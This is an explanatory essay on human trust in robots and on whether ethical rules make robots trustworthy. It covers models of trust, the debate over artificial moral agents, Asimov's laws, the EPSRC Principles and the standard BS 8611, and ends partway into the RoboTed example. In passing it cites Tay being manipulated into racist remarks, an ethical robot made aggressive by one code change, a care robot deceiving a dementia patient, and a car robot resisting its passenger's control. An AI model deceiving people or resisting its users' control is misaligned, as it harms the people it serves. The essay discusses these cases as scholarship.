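# Trust in Robots and the Role of Ethical Rules

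## What does it mean to trust a robot?

Trust in robots, a topic in psychology, engineering and philosophy, concerns people's willingness to let a machine with a body do things that could hurt them if done badly, such as handing out medicine or leading a crowd out of a burning building. Engineers long asked mainly whether such a machine works. Researchers in human-robot interaction now also ask whether people expect a robot to treat them honestly and fairly. One proposal for winning people's trust is to have robots follow ethical rules, which are stated requirements for how a machine should treat people, such as a ban on deceiving them.

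A simple case from home care shows most of the difficulties of trusting a robot. A robot reminds an older woman to take her heart tablet, and she refuses. The robot can insist, keep quiet, or tell her daughter. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a similar case, a simulated "Medication Dilemma" in which a robot detects that a resident has not taken a medicine. It can report this at once to a care worker elsewhere, which brings help quickly but may intrude on the resident's autonomy, or it can remind her again and leave the choice with her. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025), an interview study, all the groups put autonomy above care when a resident turns down a therapy session after the robot's reminder. One relative wanted the robot to "motivate but not decide". Caregivers made an exception for safety,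 for instance when a resident might get lost walking back to her room alone.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Suppose the woman tells the robot truthfully when she has skipped a tablet, and assumes that it will not use this against her. She trusts the robot, in the sense that she is willing to be vulnerable to what it does because of how she expects it to behave. Her health may suffer if the robot gets the time for a tablet wrong, and she loses some control over her own life if it passes on everything she tells it.

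Reliance is a matter of behaviour. The woman relies on the robot if she throws away her paper chart and takes her tablets when it prompts her. She might do this without trusting it, because her daughter installed it and nobody else comes by in the evening. She might also trust it but keep using the chart out of habit.

A robot is trustworthy when it and the people who make and run it have the properties that would justify a user's trust. For a robot that reminds a patient to take her tablets, this means that the clock is right, the sensor can tell a swallowed tablet from one that has slipped down the side of the chair, and the company that stores records of her refusals does not sell them. These properties do not depend on what she believes, so her trust or distrust can be mistaken.

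### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The idea of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, wanted to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. On their definition, a person who trusts expects someone else to do something that matters to her, and is willing to be vulnerable to that person's actions whether or not she can monitor or control them.

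Being willing involves no risk. The person takes a risk only when she acts, and in the model she acts only if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives in the situation. The older woman could therefore hold the same opinion of the robot throughout, let it remind her about vitamins, and refuse to let it manage her insulin. Behaviour is also a poor guide to trust in this model, because strong outside controls or a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust.

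Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of traits that make a person seem trustworthy, some with as many as ten, and reduced them to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so trusting someone's technical analysis does not mean trusting them to handle an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted person wants to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any selfish profit motive. Integrity means that the trusted person holds to principles that the person who trusts them finds acceptable. Someone who consistently follows the principle of seeking profit at all costs will therefore not be credited with integrity by people who reject that principle.

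Each trait can be present without the others. A mentor may be skilled and honest but have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then hesitate to confess a mistake to him. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works may damage the colleague's career. The model also includes a general propensity to trust, which differs from person to person and matters most before they know anything about the other. Integrity should matter most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence takes time to emerge. Each time a person takes a risk, the outcome informs their view of the other's traits.

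On this account, predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but his staff learn to keep bad news from him. Similarly, if the robot in the flat phones the daughter after every refusal, the woman will know exactly what to expect, and she may learn to say yes and hide the tablet. An ethical rule makes a robot more predictable almost by definition, but it may not make people trust the robot.

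Mayer and colleagues wrote about people, and they cautioned that their propositions might not hold outside organisations. Their definition covers only a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, they argue, but he does not trust the weather. A robot falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague, and it fits the definition if people perceive it as acting of its own will. The model also explains trust by the ability, benevolence and integrity that a person perceives in the other party, but it includes no way to check whether those perceptions are accurate.

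### Trust in automation and its calibration

Engineers supplied that standard because they had seen misplaced trust cause accidents. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls processes. They describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers that could have helped them.

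Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to reliance, which is a behaviour. Workload, lack of time or confidence in one's own skill can stop a person who trusts a machine from relying on it, so trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Mayer and colleagues identify trust with the next step after the attitude, the willingness to act, but both accounts distinguish trust from the act itself.

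Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and can lead to misuse, as on the ship. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of them and can lead to disuse, as in the mills. Lee and See also say that trust has good resolution if it changes noticeably when the machine's capability changes, and high specificity if it attaches to particular functions and moments. For example, the woman might rightly trust the robot's clock but doubt its tablet sensor, especially in poor light. A designer who accepts this account tries to make trust accurate, which sometimes means lowering it. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, likewise conclude that trust in robots should be calibrated rather than maximised.

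Lee and See plot trust against capability. But when a robot can choose whether to call a relative, the woman also needs to know what it will choose to do. Calibrated trust in a robot therefore has to match both its capability and its behavior.

Lee and See group the evidence a person should use to calibrate trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). They match these to the three traits of the earlier model.

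| Mayer and colleagues | Lee and See | What the woman would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Does the robot remind her at the right time and notice a missed tablet? |
| Integrity | Process | By what steps does it get from a refusal to a phone call, and can she accept them? |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Did its makers build it for her good, for her daughter's peace of mind, or for the data? |

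The match is weakest in the bottom row. Lee and See concede that automation lacks intentions, while loyalty and goodwill are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to it anyway as it becomes more sophisticated or begins to speak.

Neither definition is standard. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles. Ten gave no definition of trust, about as many made up their own, six used Lee and See's, and two used Mayer and colleagues'. So two experiments that both report a change in "trust" may have measured different things, and De Souza and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the contradictory findings in the literature.

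### From "does it work?" to "does it treat me rightly?"

Research on trust in automation focused mainly on competence, such as whether an autopilot can fly the aircraft, although Lee and See also considered purpose. This approach fits robots less well. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues point out that robots, unlike most automation, have bodies, often move about, and are unfamiliar to the general public. As robots come to act more like teammates than tools, people also begin to consider the intention behind what they do. Hannibal (2022), in *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots*, gives this as the reason researchers borrowed the idea of trust between people, since people seem to trust robots because of motives they assume lie behind the robots' actions. For example, if a robot phones a woman's daughter, the woman may feel that it has gone behind her back, even if it is working perfectly.

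Researchers responded by dividing trust into two kinds. Performance trust is the expectation that the robot is competent and reliable at its task. Moral trust is the expectation that it is honest, fair and considerate of the person's interests. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) likens performance trust to trust in automation and moral trust to trust between people. Of the three traits, ability fits fairly easily under performance trust, and benevolence and integrity under moral trust.

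*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) tests whether people distinguish performance trust from moral trust or just like some robots and dislike others. The study analysed 759 responses from an online sample. Each participant read a few lines about a robot at work, for example one that picks out airport passengers for searches, and rated it on a questionnaire, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT). Participants then read that the robot's behaviour had changed for better or worse, and rated it again. The changes were meant to bear on the robot's reliability, capability, ethics or sincerity. Ratings of reliability and capability rose and fell together, and so did ratings of ethics and sincerity. A statistical analysis of the changes in rating also sorted the questionnaire items into two groups, which matched performance trust and moral trust.

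This is decent evidence that trust has two parts, but not that the parts are fully separate. Ratings of each part also responded to information about the other, the two groups resembled each other more than a clean division would predict, and the changes meant to affect capability and sincerity had little effect. The participants also only read about the robot and had nothing of their own at stake. *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* (Malle, 2025) reports that about 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that they decline more readily when the robot is simpler or looks simpler. Some scholars also object in principle. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot can disappoint a person but cannot betray her, and ask whether "trust" is the right word.

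### What an ethical rule could change

If the woman refuses her medicine, the robot in the flat could remind her once more and call her daughter only if the missed dose could do serious harm, telling the woman before it calls. A robot that Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson described in Scientific American already follows a similar rule. Its ethical principle determines how often it reminds a patient to take a medication. According to Moral Machines' *machine ethics in scientific american* (2010), the robot notifies an overseer only when the patient could come to harm, or lose considerable benefit, by going without the medicine.

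Such a rule could raise performance trust by telling the woman what to expect. Lee and See found support for this in research on organisations, where rules that fit trustworthy behaviour strengthen expectations in normal situations but can have a negative effect in abnormal ones. If her doctor prescribes a new drug and nobody updates the robot's definition of "serious harm", the rule that reassured her can cause errors. The rule may also make the robot look worse at its job to a daughter who counts swallowed tablets, because a robot that accepts refusals gets fewer of them swallowed.

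The proposal's main appeal is as a basis for moral trust, since the rule limits what the robot may do to the woman and gives her fair warning. But integrity, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires principles that the trusting person accepts, and two people in one family may not accept the same ones. Later slides by the Andersons, hosted by Internet2 (2017), include a sample table that scores possible actions against several duties. On respect for autonomy, reminding scores 0, warning −1 and notifying someone −2. The woman might well agree with those scores, but her daughter might disagree after a bad night at the hospital, and could lose trust in the robot because of the same rule that led her mother to trust it.

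It is harder for a rule to make a robot seem benevolent. Mayer and colleagues observed that a strong system of control can inhibit trust, because people attribute good conduct to the controls and learn nothing about the person. If the woman hears that the robot keeps her secrets because a regulation forbids it to share them, she may credit the regulation rather than the robot. This may matter less with a machine, because it has no private motives for the rule to conceal and its makers can show some goodwill through the rules they choose. We can only find out through experiments whether people reason that way.

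The proposal to give robots ethical rules contains two claims that need different kinds of evidence. The first is that rules make people trust robots more. Researchers can test this by varying what participants see or hear of a robot's rules and recording their ratings and behaviour. The second is that rules make robots more trustworthy. Testing this means examining the robot and its makers to find out whether the rule requires the right thing, whether the robot follows it when a sensor fails or an unforeseen case arises, and whether anyone is held responsible when the robot breaks it.

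Either claim could be true while the other is false. A company could print "respects your choices" on the box without changing the software. If the woman believed the label, she would trust the robot more although it had become no more trustworthy, and she would be overtrusting it. Its engineers could instead install an excellent rule without telling anyone, and she would go on hiding her tablets from a robot that deserved more trust.

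## Could ethical rules make a robot deserve trust?

Some philosophers hold that no robot can deserve trust, however good its rules, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. On their view, a robot that keeps quiet about a woman's missed tablets is just a well-made appliance, and at most the people who built it can be called trustworthy. Anyone who wants robots to earn trust through ethical rules has to answer this objection and show what the rules add.

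### Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

The objection draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust", which distinguished trust from reliance. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) relays her point that people feel betrayed when someone they trusted lets them down, but only disappointed when something they relied on fails.

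Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, used this distinction to criticise the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. In its 2019 guidelines, the group called for trustworthiness in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations around it. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in AI, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But he thinks that trust also requires the trusted party to be capable of betrayal and to have a suitable motive, and he argues that AI meets neither condition.

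Philosophers disagree about what trust requires. On the affective account, the trusted party acts from goodwill and because someone is counting on him. AI feels nothing, so nobody's trust can motivate it. On the normative account, the trusted party has a commitment to do what he ought to do, and people can properly blame him if he does not. Ryan argues that AI cannot bear this kind of responsibility. The rational account leaves out motives and treats trust as a prediction based on someone's record. AI can meet this standard, but Ryan says that it describes only reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* takes the same view of AI in medicine.

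One of Ryan's examples, from the philosopher Nancy Potter, is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last, but they have no reason to trust him. A robot that respects a patient's refusals because of a line in its program is similar. It would stop respecting them if the company deleted that line, which could happen in the next update.

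In the other example, Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a humanoid chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife needs to get to hospital, and he tells the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, because its job is to protect the passengers, and it resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down but concedes that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, since the program left the robot no freedom to do anything else. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to earn trust with rules, because a strict rule makes the robot dependable by removing the freedom that betrayal seems to require. Ryan also quotes Onora O'Neill's remark that trust becomes redundant when outcomes are guaranteed. But no real rule guarantees an outcome, because sensors fail and companies change their software. The woman with the tablets is therefore still vulnerable and has to decide whether to trust.

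### Three replies

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that machines do not meet the usual criteria for trust. According to Ryan, he holds that people may still have "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust" in a robot that appears to them as a social other. On this social account, trust usually grows out of living together rather than weighing evidence, and people often find that they already trust someone before asking whether they should. A woman who has talked to the same robot at breakfast for a year may well trust it in this way.

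Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced, and that it can mislead people about what AI can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies that sell it. Coeckelbergh's account seems a plausible description of how people come to trust robots, but it does not show that a robot deserves their trust, because a swindler can also become part of someone's daily life.

Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of information technology, instead defines trust through delegation. In her account, an agent trusts another when it leaves a task to the other without supervision, having judged that this will serve its goals. Neither needs feelings, so the account covers trust in software and even trust between two programs. Ryan would call this reliance. The disagreement is partly about words, since the woman runs the same risk with her tablets whichever word she uses. But it also concerns what she may expect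 of the robot. If she merely relies on it, she predicts what it will do, whereas on the normative account she is also entitled to hold someone responsible if it doesn't do what it should.

Jeff Buechner and Tavani look for that entitlement in groups. They borrow Margaret Urban Walker's idea that people have a default trust in places and communities. In a city or a hospital, people expect, usually without thinking about it, that strangers will follow the practices of the place. These shared norms let people cooperate without knowing anything about each other's characters. Buechner and Tavani extend this default trust to networks that include organisations and machines as well as people, such as an eBay auction. If they are right, a robot that follows a hospital ward's norms could share in the trust that patients already have in the ward.

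Ryan replies with an example that Buechner and Tavani take from Walker, in which a passenger gets poor service on a flight and resents the airline rather than any particular member of staff. If she doesn't resent the staff, he sees no reason why she should resent the airline's software. In his view, eBay's customers rely on the website but trust the company. Ryan seems right about blame, but his reply doesn't refute the point about norms. Patients have to share corridors with a delivery robot whoever is to blame for what it does, and they can do so more easily if it gives way as a porter would.

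The most defensible reply is that trust in a robot is really trust in the people behind it. Ryan accepts trust of this kind. The roboticist Alan Winfield makes a related point in a joint paper by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*. He writes that robots have no intentions but their designers do, and that a robot built to act ethically puts the designers' good intentions into practice. Trust in these people can still involve motive, responsibility and the possibility of betrayal. If the company promised confidentiality and then sold the record of the woman's refusals, it has betrayed her, and she knows whom to accuse. However, even well-meaning designers cannot foresee everything their robot will do, so she also needs evidence about the robot itself.

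### The case for rules

Machine ethics researchers, who try to build ethical behaviour into machines, have offered several reasons why rules or principles should make robots more trustworthy. Together, these reasons form the following argument.

1. A robot that follows ethical rules treats people more predictably than a robot that does not.
2. The rules exclude some acts that would harm or wrong people.
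3. People can inspect the rules and compare the robot's conduct with them.
4. If the robot breaks a rule, or follows a bad one, the rule gives people grounds for blaming someone.
5. A robot deserves more trust if its conduct is predictable, limited and open to inspection, and if someone answers for it.

It follows that ethical rules make a robot deserve more trust.

The fifth premise is a conceptual claim about what it means to deserve trust, so no experiment could establish it. The dispute over reliance is about this premise, and even Ryan could accept a version that attributes reliability to the robot and trustworthiness to its makers. Whether a robot is predictable and open to inspection is an empirical question, and the answer will differ from one robot to the next. The premise about harm is partly conceptual, because a ban on deception excludes deception by definition, but only testing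 can show whether a robot with such a ban in its software deceives people less. The premise about blame is also partly conceptual. Philosophers can argue about who can appropriately be blamed, but whether anyone has to answer for a robot in practice depends on laws and contracts.

Some machine ethicists also predict that people will trust such robots more, which is a separate empirical claim.

### Predictability and moral judgement

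Some machine ethicists conclude that complex robots need to reason about ethics for themselves because engineers cannot foresee every situation the robots will meet. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call a robot that does this without real-time human input an artificial moral agent. Supporters of building such agents say that robots need moral reasoning because their behaviour is unpredictable, and also that moral reasoning will lead the public to trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that one cannot consistently expect a machine to be unpredictable and also expect people to trust it, though they allow that people may trust other people who are unpredictable.

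Poulsen and colleagues, a group of machine ethicists and commentators, each answered this critique, and their answers differed. Alejandro Rosas argues that unpredictability is not always dangerous. Nobody could predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, but a surprising move hurts no one. He thinks the risk comes from a robot that can work out the facts of any situation but has no moral direction, and that moral reasoning is the remedy. Erica Neely adds that we trust people based on what they do most of the time, even when they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent.

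Rosas's reply removes the contradiction. A passenger may have no idea which route a taxi driver will take but still be sure that he will not drive off with her suitcase. She needs to predict the limits of his conduct, and a rule could set the same kind of limit for a robot. But this works only if people can also predict how the robot will apply the rule.

A robot's behaviour is harder to predict when its ethical rules call for judgement. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Malcolm Ryan (not the Ryan who criticises trustworthy AI) defend artificial moral agents but concede that moral reasoning may make a machine less predictable. They cite Heather Roff and David Danks, who argue that more autonomous systems are less predictable in new circumstances. An ordinary bomb is predictable unless it malfunctions. An autonomous weapon with built-in ethical constraints might not explode if it detects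 a child nearby, which is better but harder to foresee.

The same trade-off arises over the tablets. If the robot's rule is never to call the daughter, the woman knows it won't call. If the rule is to call only when a missed dose could do serious harm, she has to guess how the robot estimates harm. Two clear rules can also conflict. Alaieri and Vellino's *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* gives the example of a robot that must keep its promises and must not deceive anyone. If it has promised to keep a secret, it may have to break one rule to obey the other, and the user can't tell which it will break unless she also knows how the robot ranks them. So simple rules about observable acts support the first premise well, but rules that require judgement may not.

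Alaieri and Vellino conclude that people need to know which principles a robot applies, and that it must apply them deterministically and predictably. They think a robot that learns from experience will be harder to trust. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that adapted its language to what its Twitter followers wrote. Some of them manipulated it into making racist and sexist remarks.

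Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would rather limit where a robot can operate than give it moral competence. AlphaGo is harmless because it does nothing except play Go. Formosa and Ryan reply that nobody can confine a self-driving car or a care robot in this way. They also consider Robbins's later idea of "envelopment", enclosing a machine's task as a dishwasher encloses the washing of dishes. For a self-driving car, this would require special zones without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan think these zones could make people less safe overall, because everyone would still depend on more dangerous human drivers elsewhere, and a person or an animal could get in.

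Care at home may allow a compromise. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, would give a robot "limited moral freedom", letting it make ethical decisions only in situations fixed in advance and only where those decisions do not interfere with safety. The robot with the tablets could then adapt its reminders to the woman's wishes but have no discretion over her insulin. She would have to accept some uncertainty about the reminders, but a mistake there would probably do little harm.

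### Are safe robots enough?

One reply to the second premise, that rules exclude some harms, is that ordinary safety engineering already does this. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that a lift door has a sensor to stop it closing on people and that a lawnmower has a guard over its blades. Nobody proposed giving either moral reasoning. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, manufacturers should build safe robots and call them safe. Calling a robot "moral" encourages users to believe that it may care for them, which could help a company's sales but would deceive its customers.

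Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, answers with a thought experiment. A robot feeds a patient who is very weak but of sound judgement, and it never hurts her. When she decides to stop eating and let herself die, the robot keeps feeding her. It has remained perfectly safe, but it may have wronged her. Formosa and Ryan describe the same conflict between safety and autonomy when a patient refuses medicine. A robot built only for safety might try to make sure she always takes it. They think safety is also too narrow an aim when a robot could prevent harm by stepping in, or when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's.

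These cases show that ethical rules can exclude wrongs that a safety engineer might never consider. They do not show that every such robot needs to reason about morality, since a manufacturer could simply program the feeding robot to stop when a competent patient refuses food. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's complaint about the word "moral" is also still valid, because this rule would protect the patient just as well without the word in the brochure.

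Ethical rules prohibit only what their author chose to prohibit, and some ethical systems would permit conduct that many users would resent. Formosa and Ryan mention a care robot that deceives a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. Its designers might defend the deception on moral grounds, but Formosa and Ryan acknowledge that it could make the robot less trustworthy.

Ethical rules can also create a new danger. In Poulsen and colleagues' paper, Winfield reports that he and Dieter Vanderelst turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so an error or an attack there could reverse its behaviour. All robots can be hacked, but Winfield thinks ethical ones are unusually vulnerable because the results could be so dangerous. Buyers therefore need to know both what the rules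 forbid and who can change them.

### Inspecting the rules

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, whose medication robot weighs a patient's autonomy against harm, make the fullest case for the third premise in Poulsen and colleagues. They want a single ethical principle to drive all of a robot's behaviour, so that people can consult it when they want a justification. The system learns this principle from cases on which specialists in applied ethics agree, and anyone can examine the cases. The Andersons require the system to resolve any contradictions as it learns. They would not let a machine act on its own where the specialists disagree about what is right.

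Neely doubts that a machine can resolve every contradiction, since ethicists are still arguing and have no settled theory. This matters less for a robot with a narrow job, because the Andersons can restrict it to cases on which people agree. But patients may not agree even when ethicists do. Inspecting the robot would at least show the woman which duties it weighs against each other, and she could then reject it for a good reason.

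Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what the public should inspect. Trust in the algorithm would require opening it to scrutiny, along with the decisions and alternatives behind it. Trust in the designers would require a code of conduct that people can read, and trust in the development process would require standards and certificates, as with Fairtrade goods. These requirements make the third premise harder to satisfy, because people cannot learn from a robot's published rules whether the software follows them or whether the company tested the robot before selling it.

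Most users will never read a learned principle or a certificate, so Winfield asks for explanations as well as transparency. An elderly person should be able to ask her care robot why it just did something and get a straightforward answer. If the robot makes ethical decisions, she should also be able to ask what it would do if she forgot her medicine. Her daughter could ask the same questions. The answers would help them predict the robot's behaviour, and over time they could check the answers against what it does.

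Alaieri and Vellino think that a robot controlled by explicit rules could explain itself much more clearly than one controlled by a neural network. AlphaGo's own developers found it difficult to say why the program had made certain mistakes and brilliant moves. Alaieri and Vellino also imagine a robot that makes the best choice in a complicated dilemma, but a human observer cannot follow its calculation and wrongly judges the choice unethical. Even if the calculation is open to inspection, the observer has no grounds for trusting the robot without an explanation that a human can understand.

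### Who takes the blame?

A written rule gives people something definite to complain about. If the company said its robot would warn the woman before calling her daughter, and the robot called without warning her, she can point to the broken promise. Alaieri and Vellino say that when designers write the rules, they are responsible for them, along with owners who know what the rules are. They think responsibility shifts towards the machine if it learned its rules from experience. They report that many people blamed Tay's racist remarks on the chatbot itself rather than on Microsoft.

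Ryan resists this shift. He quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who argues that when we blame an artefact for doing what we designed it to do, we deny our responsibility for the design. A company that puts a product on the market should answer for it, even if the product behaves in ways the company did not plan. The Andersons also want a machine's designers and builders to take the blame. They are glad that robots lack the qualities needed for moral responsibility, since they do not want machines that are free to act unethically.

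Formosa and Ryan are less consistent on this point. They argue that people do blame robots, and can therefore trust robots and feel let down by them. But earlier in the paper they warn that this habit is dangerous, because people can blame the robot when its developers or owners deserve the blame. A feeling of betrayal shows that someone trusted the robot, but not that the robot was a proper object of trust.

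Blaming people is also a problem if a robot makes some of its own decisions, because perhaps nobody had enough control over it to be fully responsible. Formosa and Ryan think this "responsibility gap" is a practical problem that regulation can solve. The law could make manufacturers or owners fully legally responsible for self-driving cars, or require all users to pay a tax or buy insurance. Formosa and Ryan compare the owner of a robot that makes some of its own decisions to a dog owner, who may have to answer for what the dog does without fully controlling it.

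Compensation from a common fund would help an injured person, but she might still want a particular individual punished. It would also give the manufacturer little reason to improve its rules unless it had to pay more when its robots caused more harm. So people can use a rule to identify what went wrong, but they need a law or a contract to decide who is responsible. Winfield adds that if robots with ethical reasoning ever become practical, they should be tested more strictly before they are certified as safe and regulated more closely once they are in use.

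### Public trust as a reason to build moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that greater public trust would be a good reason to build artificial moral agents. They say people may accept a technology that is not acceptable, as when smartphone users put up with software that tracks their location. Likewise, a robot with moral reasoning might put people at ease without giving them a good reason to feel that way.

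Poulsen answers, in Poulsen and colleagues, that people can misuse any new technology and that this is no reason to stop research. But the tracking example is about whether public acceptance justifies a practice, not the risk of misuse. He is more convincing when he agrees with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that researchers in the field need codes of conduct, standards and certification. He also thinks designers should make a robot's ethics demonstrable and make the robot sociable, as long as they do not misrepresent its ethics. Sociability could just as easily win trust for a robot with poor rules, so only demonstrable ethics would help show that the trust was deserved.

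Winfield, who builds ethical robots, shares the critics' scepticism. He says nobody will know whether ethical robots would increase public trust until someone runs proper field trials. He thinks an elderly person would come to trust a robot that consistently does what she expects, and he doubts that her trust would have much to do with its ethical behaviour. If he is right, a robot that always phoned the daughter could in time win as much trust as one that respected the mother's wishes.

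Formosa and Ryan do not base their defence of artificial moral agents on trust either, but mainly on situations in which a machine cannot avoid making a moral choice. They think moral reasoning could make a robot less predictable but help people better understand why it acts as it does, so trust might rise in one respect and fall in another. They also expect the outcome to depend on repeated contact and on whether users are trained in the principles the robot follows. They conclude that trust does not count for or against artificial moral agents in general.

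Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan would decide case by case, according to what a robot is for and where people will use it. For many simple robots, the two positions may lead to the same result. A company could sell a robot that waits for a second refusal and warns its user before it calls anyone, and publish both rules, without claiming that the robot reasons about ethics.

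## What ethical rules have been written for robots, and whom do they bind?

Writers, research councils, standards bodies and legislators have produced rules for robots since the 1940s, and these rules differ most in whom they address. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws are addressed to the robot itself. The British Principles of Robotics and most technical standards address the people who design and make robots. European law adds duties for organisations that use robots, such as care homes. Before a user trusts a robot because of a rule, she needs to know who has to obey the rule and who would notice if they did not.

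### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov, a science fiction writer, introduced his laws in the 1942 short story "Runaround". In paraphrase, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

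The laws are too vague to serve as a specification that engineers can build from and test against. The First Law depends on the word "harm", which the laws never define. In *Principles of robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) ask how a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm. If the older woman refuses her heart tablet, missing the dose may harm her health, but calling her daughter may harm her independence. An engineer who programs the robot to count only harm to her health has settled an ethical question that the law leaves open.

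The duty to prevent harm causes more trouble than the ban on injury. A robot can obey the ban by standing still. But someone is always about to come to harm somewhere, and the First Law doesn't specify how near, how likely or how serious the harm must be before the robot has to act. The duty also takes priority over the Second Law's requirement to obey orders. Suppose the woman orders the robot not to call anyone, and it predicts that the missed dose will harm her. The First Law requires it to step in despite her order. A robot that followed Asimov's laws strictly would override any refusal it expected to damage her health.

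The laws have an order of priority, but they include no way to rank two harms. If the robot could give the woman her tablet only by holding her down and bruising her, it would break the First Law whether it did so or not. The Second Law also doesn't specify whose order counts when the mother wants silence and the daughter wants a phone call. Boden and colleagues add that even people get confused about what instructions mean, and that Asimov's stories showed how to evade the laws. Asimov later added a law against harming humanity, which would be even harder to apply.

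Some engineers have built robots that follow much narrower versions of Asimov's First Law. But Boden and colleagues' main objection is that Asimov's laws bind the robots. They regard robots as tools, so they think any law should apply to the people who design and use them. Asimov's laws also don't cover trust or require honesty.

### The Principles of Robotics

Boden and colleagues wrote their own rules at a meeting in September 2010, which two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, had organised. The group included lawyers, social scientists and people from industry and the arts as well as roboticists. It published five principles online in 2011, each in a semi-legal wording and a simpler one for the public. In brief:

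1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. People, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that they are machines.
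5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

The commentary on the second principle discusses a case much like that of the woman with the tablets. A care robot could usefully collect information about a vulnerable person around the clock and send it to a hospital. Designers have to weigh this benefit against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, for example by refusing treatment. Unlike Asimov's First Law, the second principle allows designers to weigh these considerations, but it gives them little help in deciding how to do so.

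For the fifth principle, the group considered how Britain deals with cars, which all have a registered keeper, and with dogs and cats, whose owners don't have to register. Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog owner. Boden and colleagues prefer to treat robots like cars, because people harmed by a robot may want compensation and need to know where to start. They suggest a public register, or a searchable online licence that names the robot's maker and the person who acquired it. The designer and the user could still share the blame if a design fault and a user's modification both contributed to an accident.

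The group meant the five EPSRC principles to inform debate, not to be hard-and-fast laws, so nobody enforces them. *Analysis of the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* (Gning, Davis and colleagues, 2017) finds that the principles overlap and questions whether they are sufficient.

Boden and colleagues want society to introduce robots in a way that is likely to win public trust, and they say the third principle is meant to assure safety and security so that people can trust robots. They also wrote seven messages for researchers, intended to earn trust in the field itself. One commits roboticists to contacting journalists who publish false accounts of their work. These are reasonable hopes, but the group offered no evidence that the principles would fulfil them.

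### Standards for makers

A technical standard turns general principles into something a company can apply. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes several types, including specifications, which set explicit requirements; guidelines, which offer information or options; and definitions, which fix terminology. A standard binds only those who adopt it, unless a law or contract makes it mandatory.

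The British standard BS 8611, first published in 2016, incorporates the Principles of Robotics. It is a guideline on ethical risk assessment, which extends the method engineers use for physical dangers. *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes it as almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and an ethical risk is the probability that the harm will occur, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. The standard lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception and loss of trust, with advice on reducing each one and checking that the remedy works.

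Winfield and Winkle demonstrate the method on RoboTed, an imaginary teddy bear with cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. Parents can also use it to mind a child remotely by watching, listening and speaking through it.

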